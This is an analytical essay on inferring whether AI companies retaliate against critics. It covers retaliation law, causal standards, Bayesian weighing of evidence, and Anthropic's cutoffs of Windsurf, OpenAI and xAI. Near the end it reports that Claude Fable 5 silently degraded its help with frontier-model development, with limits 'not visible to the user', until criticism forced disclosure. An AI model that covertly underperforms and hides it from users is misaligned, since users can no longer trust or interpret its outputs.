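# Telling retaliation from ordinary business conduct in AI companies' treatment of critics

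## What counts as retaliation, and how motive is inferred

A company retaliates when it harms someone at least partly because that person criticised it or reported on it. Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have more ways to do this than most firms. They employ the people who know most about the models' faults. They sell the access outside researchers need to study the models, and they can quickly close an account. They also sign contracts with outside testers and can pay for lawsuits that a small nonprofit could hardly afford to defend against.

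These powers all have ordinary uses. Employees leak trade secrets, users break the terms of service, and a company in a lawsuit may need documents that people don't want to hand over. In a typical dispute, both sides agree on what the company did but disagree about why. The company gives a reason, such as a breach of terms or a lack of capacity, and the critic calls it a pretext, meaning that it was not the real reason.

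A critic may have broken a rule, and the managers who enforced it may also have been angry about the criticism. Lawyers call this a mixed motive, and it still counts as retaliation, because the criticism need only have been part of the reason. Retaliation doesn't require malice either. A manager may think well of an engineer and still dismiss her because her report to a regulator has made trouble for the firm. American law takes this view in at least one field. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) that a whistleblower suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 federal law on corporate fraud, need not prove that the employer acted with retaliatory intent.

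### Cause, lawfulness and deterrence

Arguments about these cases tend to confuse three questions: whether the criticism caused the act, whether the act was lawful, and whether it deterred other critics. The answer to one does not settle the others. Suppose a company closes a researcher's account because she mocked its chief executive, and tells her so. That is retaliation, but in the United States it is probably lawful. Now suppose an automated filter closes her account because her traffic looks like an attack, and the staff who confirm the closure have never heard of her. That is not retaliation, but her colleagues see only that a critic has lost access, and some of them may decide to keep quiet. When people withhold criticism for fear of the consequences, it is called a chilling effect, and a company can cause one without retaliating against anyone.

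An action can therefore be retaliation even if it was legal, and it can frighten people without being retaliation. Lawfulness, deterrence and cause also require different evidence. Lawfulness depends on statutes and contracts, which outsiders can often read. Assessing deterrence requires studying other researchers and employees. Cause is the hardest to establish, because most of the evidence is in the company's own files and its managers' memories.

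### What American law forbids

The US Constitution's First Amendment protects freedom of speech against governments, not private companies. A public school board may violate it by dropping a teacher for talking to a radio station, but a software company does not violate it by dropping a customer for the same remark. A private company may therefore often lawfully stop dealing with a critic, and even announce that the criticism is why, unless a contract or a specific statute prevents it. The rulings on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic differ from most disputes about AI companies because the government was the accused party.

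Many of those statutes concern employment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination at work and, as SCOTUSblog's *Details* explains, retaliation by an employer against a worker who complains of discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law, interpreted it in its *Enforcement Guidance on Retaliation and Related Issues* (2016). According to the National Law Review's summary, a claim under that guidance has three elements: the employee did something the law protects, the employer took a materially adverse action, and the two were causally connected.

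California protects a wider range of reports. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code covers an employee who shares information that she reasonably believes discloses a violation of a statute or regulation. Kruger (2022), writing for the Supreme Court of California in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, says the section protects reports to a government agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. SB 53, a more recent California law, adds protections meant for the staff of AI developers.

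"Protected activity" is a much narrower category than criticism. An engineer who calls her employer reckless on a podcast has criticised it, but she has not disclosed a violation to anyone on Kruger's list. An outside researcher with a customer account is not the company's employee. The company could retaliate against either of them, and these statutes might give them no claim.

### One dismissal under three causal standards

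Where the law forbids retaliation, courts still have to decide how much the criticism must have contributed to the company's action. They use several standards, and a critic can win under one and lose under another on the same facts.

Suppose Marta, an engineer at an AI company in California, reports to a state agency that the company skipped a safety test required by regulation. Five weeks later the company dismisses her. It says it did so because she copied confidential files to her own laptop, which she did. At trial, the jurors become sure that her report came up when the managers met and that it counted against her, but they cannot settle whether it made a difference. The company has dismissed most, but not all, of the people who copied files, and the jurors put the chance that it would have dismissed Marta anyway at 65 per cent.

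Under the strictest standard, the report must be a but-for cause of the dismissal, meaning that the dismissal would not have happened without it. It need not be the only cause. According to SCOTUSblog's *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Title VII retaliation claims must meet this standard. If Marta had complained of discrimination instead of a skipped test, she would have to meet it in a Title VII suit. She would fail, because by the jurors' figures there is only a 35 per cent chance that she would have kept her job by staying silent.

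The standard for government employers comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle, an untenured Ohio teacher, had quarrelled with a colleague who then slapped him, argued with cafeteria staff, sworn about pupils, and made an obscene gesture at two girls. He later gave the contents of a memo on teachers' dress to a radio station, which reported it on the news. About a month after that, the superintendent recommended against rehiring him. When asked why, the superintendent cited both the call to the radio station and the obscene gesture in writing.

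The lower courts ordered the school board to take Doyle back because the call was constitutionally protected and had played a "substantial part" in the decision. The justices unanimously set that ruling aside and established a two-step test. The employee must first show that protected speech was a motivating factor. The employer can then escape liability through the same-decision defence, by showing by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it would have reached the same decision without the speech. The justices reasoned that without this defence, a weak employee who spoke out would become harder to drop than an equally weak colleague who had kept quiet.

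If Marta worked for a public university and her report counted as protected speech, she could easily show that it was a "motivating factor". She would still lose, as she does under the but-for rule, because there is a 65 per cent chance that the employer would have treated her the same way if she had said nothing. Both rules depend on that likelihood, but they place the burden of proof on different sides. Suppose the company kept no record of how it had treated other people who copied files, and the jurors cannot get past fifty-fifty. Marta would then lose under the but-for rule, but the employer would lose under *Mt. Healthy*.

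California goes further in the employee's favour. Its legislature added section 1102.6 to the Labor Code in 2003, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under the text in force at the start of 2026, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, the employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence that her whistleblowing was a "contributing factor". Kruger adopts a federal appeals court's broad reading of that phrase, which covers anything that "tends to affect in any way the outcome of the decision". The employer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for "legitimate, independent reasons".

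"Clear and convincing" has no official percentage. If Marta's jurors take it to mean something like 75 per cent, the company's 65 per cent falls short and she wins. The standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2025), also requires the employer to show that it would have dismissed her "anyway at that time". A company that would have discovered the files at its next audit, four months later, has not shown this.

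| Standard | Whose claims | What the employee must show | What the employer must then show | Marta, at 65 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Employees who complained of discrimination, under Title VII | Without the complaint, no dismissal | Nothing further | Loses |
| Motivating factor | Public employees, under the First Amendment | Speech helped to motivate the dismissal | Same decision anyway, more likely than not | Loses |
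| Contributing factor | California whistleblowers | The report played some part | Same decision anyway, at that time, by clear and convincing evidence | Wins |

The argument for the stricter rules is that people complain strategically. According to the employers' law firm Littler, Justice Anthony Kennedy worried at the argument in *Nassar* about the failing employee who claims retaliation as a "defensive mechanism". Retaliation claims were common by then, appearing in 38 per cent of all EEOC charges in 2012. The argument for California's rule is that the employer knows why it acted and holds the records, so it should bear the consequences when the records are thin. PPG, the paint company in *Lawson*, objected that such a low bar would send meritless claims to trial. Kruger answered that an employer can raise the same-decision defence before trial, and that anyone who thinks the bar is too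 low should take it up with the legislature.

"Contributing factor" is the only one of these standards that roughly matches the ordinary meaning of retaliation. The but-for test measures how much difference the criticism made, which is also worth knowing. An employer that wins with the same-decision defence has not shown that the criticism played no part, and in Marta's case everyone on the jury believes that it did play a part.

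### Testing for pretext

Defendants seldom admit their motives, so courts needed an orderly way to infer them from circumstances. The usual method comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 U.S. Supreme Court case. Green, a mechanic, had joined a "stall-in", a protest meant to block the roads to the company's plant at rush hour. When the company later advertised for mechanics, he applied and it turned him down. Green said the company rejected him because of his race and civil rights work, while the company said it did so because of the stall-in.

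The justices set out three steps. The complainant first makes a *prima facie* case, a basic showing that raises suspicion. Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, applied for an open job he was qualified for, and was rejected, and that the employer kept looking for applicants. In retaliation cases, courts instead require protected activity, an adverse act, and some causal link between them. The employer must then give a legitimate reason supported by some evidence, but at this step it does not have to prove that the reason was the true one. The complainant then has to prove that the reason was a pretext.

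Under this test, Marta's report and her dismissal five weeks later are probably enough to begin her case. The company then gives the files as its reason. Marta must now prove that the files were not the real reason, which she can't do because they were one of the real reasons. The flaw, as Kruger points out, is that the test presumes the employer had one true reason, so it can't account for mixed motives.

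Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's stores in Southern California. By his account, his supervisor, Clarence Moore, ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had asked for, so that Lowe's would have to sell it off cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice, anonymously, to the company's ethics hotline and told Moore directly that he would not do it. Some months later, Moore and Moore's own boss recommended firing him for failing to meet the goals of a performance plan. The federal trial court applied *McDonnell Douglas*, found too little evidence of pretext, and ended the claim without a trial. The California Supreme Court held that a section 1102.5 plaintiff does not have to satisfy that test. It did not decide whether PPG had retaliated, because the federal appeals court had asked it only which test to use.

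The test remains in use in federal discrimination law despite repeated challenges. When the Supreme Court declined to hear one in *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, Thomas (2025) dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test* quotes him as saying that the pretext stage "demands more than the text of Title VII". The justices declined another challenge, *Licinio v. New York*, in January 2026, and Employment Law Worldview (2026) notes that federal courts still disagree about the test's role. They declined again later that year, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*. Licinio's lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation say that he could point to suspicious timing, no earlier performance problems, and a university representative's admission about why it demoted him, but still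 could not get past the pretext stage. This is one side's account, but it gives an idea of how much evidence a plaintiff can bring and still lose.

People outside court just as commonly assume that an action had only one reason. A company may consider the matter closed once it proves that a researcher broke its terms, while the researcher's friends conclude that it retaliated once they prove that executives resented him. He may have broken the terms and also been resented.

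### Which evidence discriminates

Evidence helps decide between two explanations only to the extent that it is more probable under one than the other. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the probability of seeing the evidence if the act was retaliation by the probability of seeing it if the act was not. A ratio of 5 is useful evidence of retaliation, a ratio below 1 favours the company, and a ratio of 1 favours neither explanation, however damning the evidence looks.

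People notice timing first. A dismissal two days after a complaint looks bad, and Constangy's *EEOC Retaliation Guidance, Part 3*, a law firm's checklist for employers, says "Fresh is bad; old and stale is good." The checklist also warns that closeness in time does not guarantee the employee a victory, and that some employers remember complaints for a long time. Kennedy's worry applies here too. If people who expect dismissal complain first, complaints will precede dismissals that were coming anyway. It therefore helps to know when the process began. If the company opened its investigation before the criticism appeared, timing favours the company. Lawson's record is unclear on this point. His scores had dropped and he was often missing his sales targets, and PPG put him on the performance plan the same spring that he says Moore's orders began.

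Comparators, people who did the same thing as the critic but had not criticised the company, are better evidence. Comparing them with the critic comes close to an experiment, because the breach stays fixed and only the criticism varies. In *McDonnell Douglas*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that evidence that the company had kept or rehired white employees who took part in acts of "comparable seriousness" would be "especially relevant". The Court said general statistics about an employer could also help, though they might not settle the question for an individual decision.

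Comparing a suspended critic with other users can be misleading. A researcher who publishes what he extracted from a model also publishes evidence of his own breach. Other users may have done the same thing in private, and the company may not have acted because it never noticed. In that case, the researcher's post led to his suspension only by making the breach visible. The right comparator would be someone who published an equally revealing post full of praise, and such people are hard to find.

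It also matters whether the rule existed before the criticism. In *Mt. Healthy*, the school board did not suggest that Doyle had broken any established policy, and the U.S. Supreme Court described its reaction to the radio call as "ad hoc". A rule written the week after a critical article is suspicious, although an article sometimes exposes a gap that any careful company would close. An old rule proves less than companies like to think, because terms of service can be so broad that many customers break them and the company can use them against anyone it chooses. It is therefore important to know how often the company had enforced the rule.

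When a company changes its explanation, it is natural to infer that the earlier one was false. The EEOC's guidance leaves room for this inference. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Releases New Guidance on Retaliation Claims*, an employer with credible and unrebutted evidence of a legitimate reason will prevail, but the employee may "discredit" the explanation. A change is stronger evidence when it replaces the first explanation than when it adds detail. A support desk that first writes "unusual activity" and later names the relevant clause has added detail, but a company that first blames a budget cut and later alleges misconduct has given a different reason, which is seldom necessary when the decision was honest.

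Departures from normal procedure can also suggest a motive. If a company usually warns, waits and hears an appeal, but skips all three, something was different about the case. Human Resources Director's *Appeals court revives retaliation claim over employer's accelerated removal timing* (2026) reports that in 2026 an American appeals court revived a retaliation claim over an employee's accelerated removal because of the employer's own removal letter. But companies also skip steps in emergencies, for example by not sending a warning when they believe someone is stealing their model.

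Whether a permanent ban for a trivial breach is disproportionate depends on how the company usually punishes similar breaches. An outsider who does not know the usual penalty can only guess whether the ban is harsher. Penalties under severe security rules can look disproportionate in every case even when the company applies them equally to everyone.

Inferring motive also depends on who made the decision and what they knew. Nobody can punish criticism they have never heard of, so proof that the decision-maker didn't know about it nearly ends the case. But an executive who didn't know may be approving what an angry manager recommended. Moore, whom Lawson had defied, remained his supervisor, kept attending the store visits where PPG scored Lawson, and then joined in recommending his dismissal. Constangy sensibly advises employers to bring in someone else when the person recommending the action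 is also named in the complaint. But a well-advised company will do this whether or not its motive is retaliatory, so having done it proves rather little.

An internal document that reveals a retaliatory motive is very strong evidence and can outweigh everything else. The superintendent's letter to Doyle named the radio call as a reason, so nobody had to infer the motive from dates. But outsiders seldom see such documents unless a lawsuit forces their release, and people who know this are careful about what they write, so the lack of a damning document is only weak evidence against retaliation.

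### A worked case in numbers

Bayes' rule can combine these pieces of evidence. We start with the *prior odds*, the odds that an act of this sort is retaliation before we look at the details, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence to get the *posterior odds*. Odds of a to b correspond to a probability of a/(a + b).

In this invented example, a researcher studies a company's chatbot through API access, which lets his own software use the model. Such access usually requires a secret key that the company can revoke. He publishes a critical post every five weeks. One day the company revokes his key, saying that he broke its terms by sending automated queries. The example assumes that when a company revokes a critic's key and cites a breach of terms, one in ten of those revocations happens at least partly because of the criticism. The prior odds are then 1 to 9. All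 the figures here are made up to show the method.

| Evidence | Probability if retaliation | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The revocation came within a week of a critical post | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
| The company skipped the warning that its policy promises | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 |
| It later replaced its first explanation with another | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Three users who had never criticised it lost access that month for the same conduct | 0.15 | 0.60 | 1/4 |

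The 0.20 in the timing row follows from his habits: if he posts every five weeks, a revocation on a random day has a one in five chance of landing in the week after a post. Multiplying everything gives

1/9 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 12/9,

or odds of 4 to 3, a probability of about 57 per cent. Retaliation is now slightly more likely than not, in the sense that criticism contributed. Whether he would have kept his key had he been silent is a further question, and this sum does not touch it.

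The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. Someone who thinks that only one such revocation in fifty is retaliatory ends with odds of 12 to 49, or about 20 per cent, while someone who starts at even odds ends at 92 per cent on the same evidence. Two people can therefore agree on every fact in the table, both reason soundly, and still disagree about whether the company retaliated.

A worse problem is that the ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, and two of them probably aren't. Staff who close an account in a hurry tend to skip the warning and also get their first explanation wrong. Suppose that the company's explanation changes in 10 per cent of innocent revocations overall, but in 40 per cent of those where it also skipped the warning. In retaliatory revocations, the explanation changes 40 per cent of the time whether or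 not there was a warning. Given the skipped warning, the changed explanation is then equally probable under both accounts. Its ratio is 1 instead of 4, so the odds of retaliation fall to 3 to 9, and the probability falls from 57 per cent to 25 per cent. If the link is weaker and the innocent figure is 20 per cent, the ratio is 2 and the probability is 40 per cent. Lists of suspicious circumstances often involve this kind of double counting, because several items that result from the same rushed decision are little more evidence than one.

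If the researcher instead posted every week, any revocation would fall within a week of a post, whatever the motive. Timing would then have a ratio of exactly 1, and the probability would drop from 57 per cent to 31 per cent. If the skipped warning and the changed explanation were also fully linked, the odds would return to their starting value of 1 to 9.

If a critic posts every g weeks, an unrelated revocation has a 1/g probability of falling in the week after a post. For a retaliatory revocation, that probability is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio for timing can never exceed g. The maximum is 26 for someone who speaks up twice a year and 2 for someone who posts once a fortnight. The best-known critics of AI companies tend to post far more often than once a fortnight.

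Timing can still suggest retaliation when a company revokes a constant critic's access, but only if the revocation closely follows an unusual criticism, such as the one post in fifty that reached a newspaper or the first to name an executive. An investigator has to decide what counts as unusual before checking the dates, because among fifty posts there will nearly always be one close to the revocation that seems in hindsight to have provoked it.

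## Anthropic's cutoffs of Windsurf and OpenAI in 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew most of its supply of Claude, its family of AI models, from Windsurf, a small coding company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Executives rarely explain such decisions in public, but one of Anthropic's did that month. Around the end of July, Anthropic also withdrew Claude from OpenAI. Neither company was a critic in the way a journalist or a safety researcher is, but both cutoffs look at first sight like the kind of act critics complain about. The contract terms Anthropic invoked against OpenAI also bind critics who use Claude.

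### Windsurf

Windsurf, formerly called Codeium, makes a coding tool that lets programmers choose which AI model helps them. It bought Claude in bulk to supply to its users. OpenAI reportedly agreed in April 2025 to buy the company, according to Tech.az. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 the following month, three other coding tools (Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot) had direct access immediately, but Windsurf did not.

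In early June Anthropic told Windsurf that it would also withdraw nearly all its direct supply of the older Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) puts the notice at less than five days, while Windsurf's account, in Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), puts it at "less than a week". Windsurf took the models away from its free users, discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and sought Claude capacity from other suppliers. Programmers could still use Claude in Windsurf with their own API key, which meant opening an account with Anthropic and paying it directly.

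Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay and had kept Claude among its recommended models. It also said Anthropic's conduct would "harm many in the industry, not just Windsurf". Techzine reports that Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, called the decision disappointing, partly because of the short notice.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the company's explanation at a conference the same week. He first said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to serve customers who would be working with it "sustainably" in the future, then added that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (TechCrunch, *Anthropic's Jared Kaplan on the Future of AI Agents*, 2025). Asked about Cursor, a much bigger customer that was already building its own models, he said he expected to work with it for a long time. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access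 for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) took his remarks to confirm that the takeover was the main reason and capacity an additional one.

The two reasons are reasonably compatible. A capacity shortage explains why Anthropic had to turn a customer away, and the takeover explains why it chose Windsurf. The shortage alone can't fully explain the cutoff, because Anthropic had enough capacity for three other coding tools while refusing a customer that offered to pay.

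Kaplan's candour has some value as evidence because it risked worrying other startups. The interviewer immediately pointed out that they had just watched Anthropic cut off a customer and might wonder whether they were next. An executive who wanted to hide a grudge could have mentioned only the shortage, which sounds like bad luck.

In July the OpenAI deal fell through, Windsurf's leaders went to Google, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, took over what remained. By 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had never before supplied directly to Windsurf. Anthropic could have restored access to its models because OpenAI was no longer set to own Windsurf, or because its supply of computing power was changing. Kaplan had said in June that Anthropic hoped to expand that supply greatly over the next couple of months.

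The July restoration is evidence against the view that Anthropic was punishing Windsurf. Windsurf had recommended Claude before the cutoff and criticized Anthropic only afterwards, so the criticism cannot have caused the cutoff. If Anthropic had wanted to punish complaints, it had more reason to withhold Claude in July than in June. It supplied Claude anyway, and Windsurf left the complaint on its website, below the news that access had been restored.

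### OpenAI

Anthropic's cutoff of OpenAI became public on 1 August 2025, shortly before the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access after finding that its engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Christopher Nulty, an Anthropic spokesman, told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the GPT-5 launch, which he called "a direct violation of our terms of service".

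The terms forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. They also forbid reverse engineering, which means taking apart or probing a product to work out how it is made. The same language appears in terms that Anthropic (2024) issued in March 2024, well over a year before either cutoff.

The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, summarising Wired's reporting, says OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing and responses to dangerous prompts, including ones about self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, said it was "industry standard" to evaluate other companies'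 systems to measure progress and improve safety. She called Anthropic's decision disappointing but said OpenAI respected it, and noted that OpenAI had left its own API open to Anthropic.

Nulty complained about staff using a coding tool, while Wong defended a different practice, comparing models. Anthropic agreed that comparison was standard practice and said it would go on allowing API access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". If OpenAI's engineers used Claude Code to write software that went into GPT-5, they broke the rule as most people would read it. If they only ran the same prompts through both companies' models, they seem to have done nothing beyond what Anthropic had just called standard.

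The most common case is probably a mixed one, in which a test that looked harmless when the developer ran it ends up helping to build a competing product. A developer that finds its model losing to Claude at some coding task will usually fix the model. Anthropic could see the prompts OpenAI sent, but it could not have learned from them alone what OpenAI's engineers did with the results. VentureBeat later described the benchmarking and safety testing as the practice that Anthropic had treated as a violation, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to keep allowing it.

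### The promise of access for evaluation

It is unclear to whom Anthropic made that promise. Crouse understood Anthropic to mean that OpenAI would have access for evaluation, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify.

OpenAI and Anthropic had run joint safety tests earlier that year. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* dates the tests to early summer 2025 and reports that OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. Dataconomy reports that each company gave the other access to versions of its models with reduced safeguards, and that Anthropic later cut off a separate OpenAI team's access. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the tests and the cutoff were unrelated.

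Those tests came before the cutoff, so they cannot show that Anthropic kept its word afterwards. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) wrote that the companies had "collaborated at times" on evaluating each other's models before release. That doesn't fit the 2025 tests well, because Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were already on sale, so it may refer to later work, but Fortune gave no dates. The public evidence leaves open whether OpenAI's evaluators ever got their access back, and settling that would take something like a dated approval from Anthropic.

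### Breach, competition or punishment

A breach of terms could explain only the OpenAI cutoff. Kaplan did not accuse Windsurf of any violation. The problem was that OpenAI might soon buy it.

Competition explains both cutoffs. It also accounts for most of the breach explanation, because the rule that OpenAI allegedly broke is a rule against competing. A bank's programmers could have used Claude Code exactly as OpenAI's did, and Anthropic would have welcomed the business. The two explanations therefore conflict less than the companies implied, since Anthropic had an interest in keeping Claude away from a rival and had written that interest into its contract. The timing also fits, as The Decoder noted that OpenAI reportedly wanted GPT-5 to beat its rivals at programming, where Claude Code was ahead.

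The evidence that Anthropic cut off OpenAI as punishment is thin. Fortune reported hostility between the two companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest", and he and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to hold hands for a group photograph with India's prime minister. But Fortune was describing recent events in March 2026, more than half a year after the cutoff, so these incidents can't have motivated it. The rivalry is older, and earlier resentment could have played a part. However, Anthropic gave OpenAI versions of its models with reduced safeguards in early summer, which it would have been unlikely to do if it held a grudge then. Wong also had every opportunity to call the cutoff retaliation, but called it disappointing.

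The known facts of both cutoffs can be explained without assuming that criticism played any part, though they don't rule out that someone at Anthropic enjoyed the decision.

### Other rivals, and an exception

Anthropic has since restricted other companies, and those cases help show whether it was following a rule about competitors. In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor. VentureBeat, citing the journalist Kylie Robison, quotes a memo in which the xAI co-founder Tony Wu told his team about "a new policy Anthropic is enforcing for all its major competitors". Wu was repeating what Cursor had told him, so the memo is a third-hand account of Anthropic's policy. In another passage, quoted in Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*, Wu conceded that losing Claude would hurt productivity and said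 it would push xAI to develop its own coding models.

Wu's memo describes a policy based on who the customer is, but a later report suggests that xAI's conduct would have been reason enough to cut it off. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which relies on The Information, xAI had spent months training a coding model on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. After the cutoff, xAI's engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and an intermediary. If that is right, xAI did what the contract most plainly forbids, and Anthropic would have had grounds to act even against a company it had no quarrel with.

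Anthropic's September 2025 rule on Chinese-controlled companies depends on ownership. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic was closing the workarounds that Ant Financial and others had used to reach Claude Code. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of massive distillation. Some of these companies are rivals, but the rule would also cover a Chinese shipping firm that has never trained a model or publicly mentioned Anthropic. It is therefore a poor test of how Anthropic treats competitors, and an even poorer test of how it treats critics.

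Anthropic's treatment of Cursor suggests that it does not cut off every competitor. In August 2026 SpaceX, which by then included xAI, bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock. This made Cursor a coding tool owned by a rival model developer, as Windsurf had seemed about to become in 2025. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown responded that Anthropic would increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor.

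Anthropic gave no reason for staying in Cursor, but State of AI suggests two. Claude was the most heavily used family of models in Cursor, so leaving would have cost Anthropic a great deal of revenue, and Anthropic had been renting computing capacity from SpaceX since May. It badly needed that capacity. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* quotes Amodei as saying in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen something closer to eightyfold. A shortage of computing power had been one of the reasons for cutting off Windsurf in 2025, when OpenAI was expected to buy it, but a year later the shortage gave Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms with a rival.

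OpenAI dropped Cursor after SpaceX acquired it. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. It proposed to end the supply on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, which it said was the longest the contract allowed. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) described the decision as a competitive advantage for Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf looks abrupt next to 76 days' notice, but the length of notice depends on the contract, and Windsurf's may have required very little.

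| Customer | Tie to a rival developer | What Anthropic did | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | OpenAI expected to buy it | Withdrew most direct supply | Short capacity, and reluctance to sell to OpenAI |
| Windsurf, July 2025 | None, after Cognition took over | Supplied Claude Sonnet 4 | None in Windsurf's update |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Rival itself | Revoked API access | Breach of terms |
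| xAI, January 2026 | Rival itself | Blocked Claude in Cursor | Policy on "major competitors", by Wu's account |
| Cursor, August 2026 | SpaceX, the owner of xAI, bought it | Promised more capacity | None given |

Anthropic withdrew Claude only where the customer was a rival or seemed about to belong to one. Cursor was in the same position but kept its access, which suggests that Anthropic enforces its rule when it benefits from doing so. That is normal commercial behaviour, but it means that the rule explains little about any one decision to apply it.

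Every customer in the table competed with Anthropic or had ties to a company that did, so the table cannot show what happens to critics who don't compete with Anthropic. To separate the effect of criticism from that of competition, we would need cases involving such critics, as well as competitors who had not criticised Anthropic. The same question comes up with individuals such as the developer Peter Steinberger, whose account Anthropic suspended.

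### How the same rule reaches critics

Suppose Daniel, a university researcher, has written several articles arguing that Anthropic exaggerates the safety of its models. To test one of his claims, he trains a small open model on 20,000 of Claude's answers and checks whether Claude's faults carry over. He publishes the model, the answers and a tool for repeating the test. Anthropic closes his account, citing the ban on competing use.

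Anthropic could plausibly argue that nearly everything Daniel did broke its terms. His model answers questions, as Claude does, and anyone can download it free. Probing Claude to learn how it produces its answers might count as reverse engineering. The 2024 terms also forbid customers to support a third party's attempt at any of the banned conduct, and a public file of 20,000 Claude answers is quite useful to someone who wants to train a competitor. Daniel could have asked for express approval beforehand, but then the company he criticises would have decided whether he could do the research. A refusal would not show up in a count of suspensions.

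Daniel would have few ways to contest the closure. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks contract terms, has a machine-written summary of Anthropic's terms in force from 17 June 2025. It says Anthropic may suspend access without liability once it determines that there is a security or compliance problem, and that disputes go to binding arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so even if Daniel won, other researchers might never see the documents that explained the decision.

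Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how easily a measure against rivals can catch researchers. The model's safeguards made it less effective when somebody asked for help with developing frontier models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the system card, the document Anthropic publishes about a model's testing and safeguards, which linked the measure to the existing ban on building competing models. The card also said that the limits would "not be visible to the user", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secrecy "appalling", and Fortune (2026) reported objections from both critics of Anthropic's closed approach and some of its usual allies. Within days Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the limits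 visible, as Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, but it did not remove them.

Those safeguards responded to what a user asked for, and nothing in the system card's description suggests that they singled out critics. But their secrecy made any retaliation harder to detect. A researcher whose results suddenly got worse could not have told whether the model was weak at the task, a filter had reacted to the subject, or somebody had restricted the account, and so would have had no clear reason to compare their treatment with that of other users.

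To find out whether Anthropic had turned the ban on Daniel because of his articles, an investigator would need its enforcement record for everyone who had done something similar. Imagine that the company had identified 400 accounts whose owners trained models on Claude's answers. Forty belong to public critics, and the company has closed 12 of them, or 30 per cent. Of the other 360 it has closed 38, or about 11 per cent. That looks bad for the company. Now divide the accounts by how many answers they collected:

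| Accounts | Critics closed | Others closed |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale collection | 11 of 20 (55 per cent) | 22 of 40 (55 per cent) |
| Small-scale collection | 1 of 20 (5 per cent) | 16 of 320 (5 per cent) |
| All | 12 of 40 (30 per cent) | 38 of 360 (11 per cent) |

In these invented figures, the company treated critics and others identically at each scale of collection. Critics lost more accounts because half of them collected on a large scale, compared with one in nine of the others. Counting only closed accounts would therefore have wrongly suggested retaliation. With different figures, the same count could hide real retaliation, if critics tended to commit milder breaches but lost their accounts as often as everyone else.

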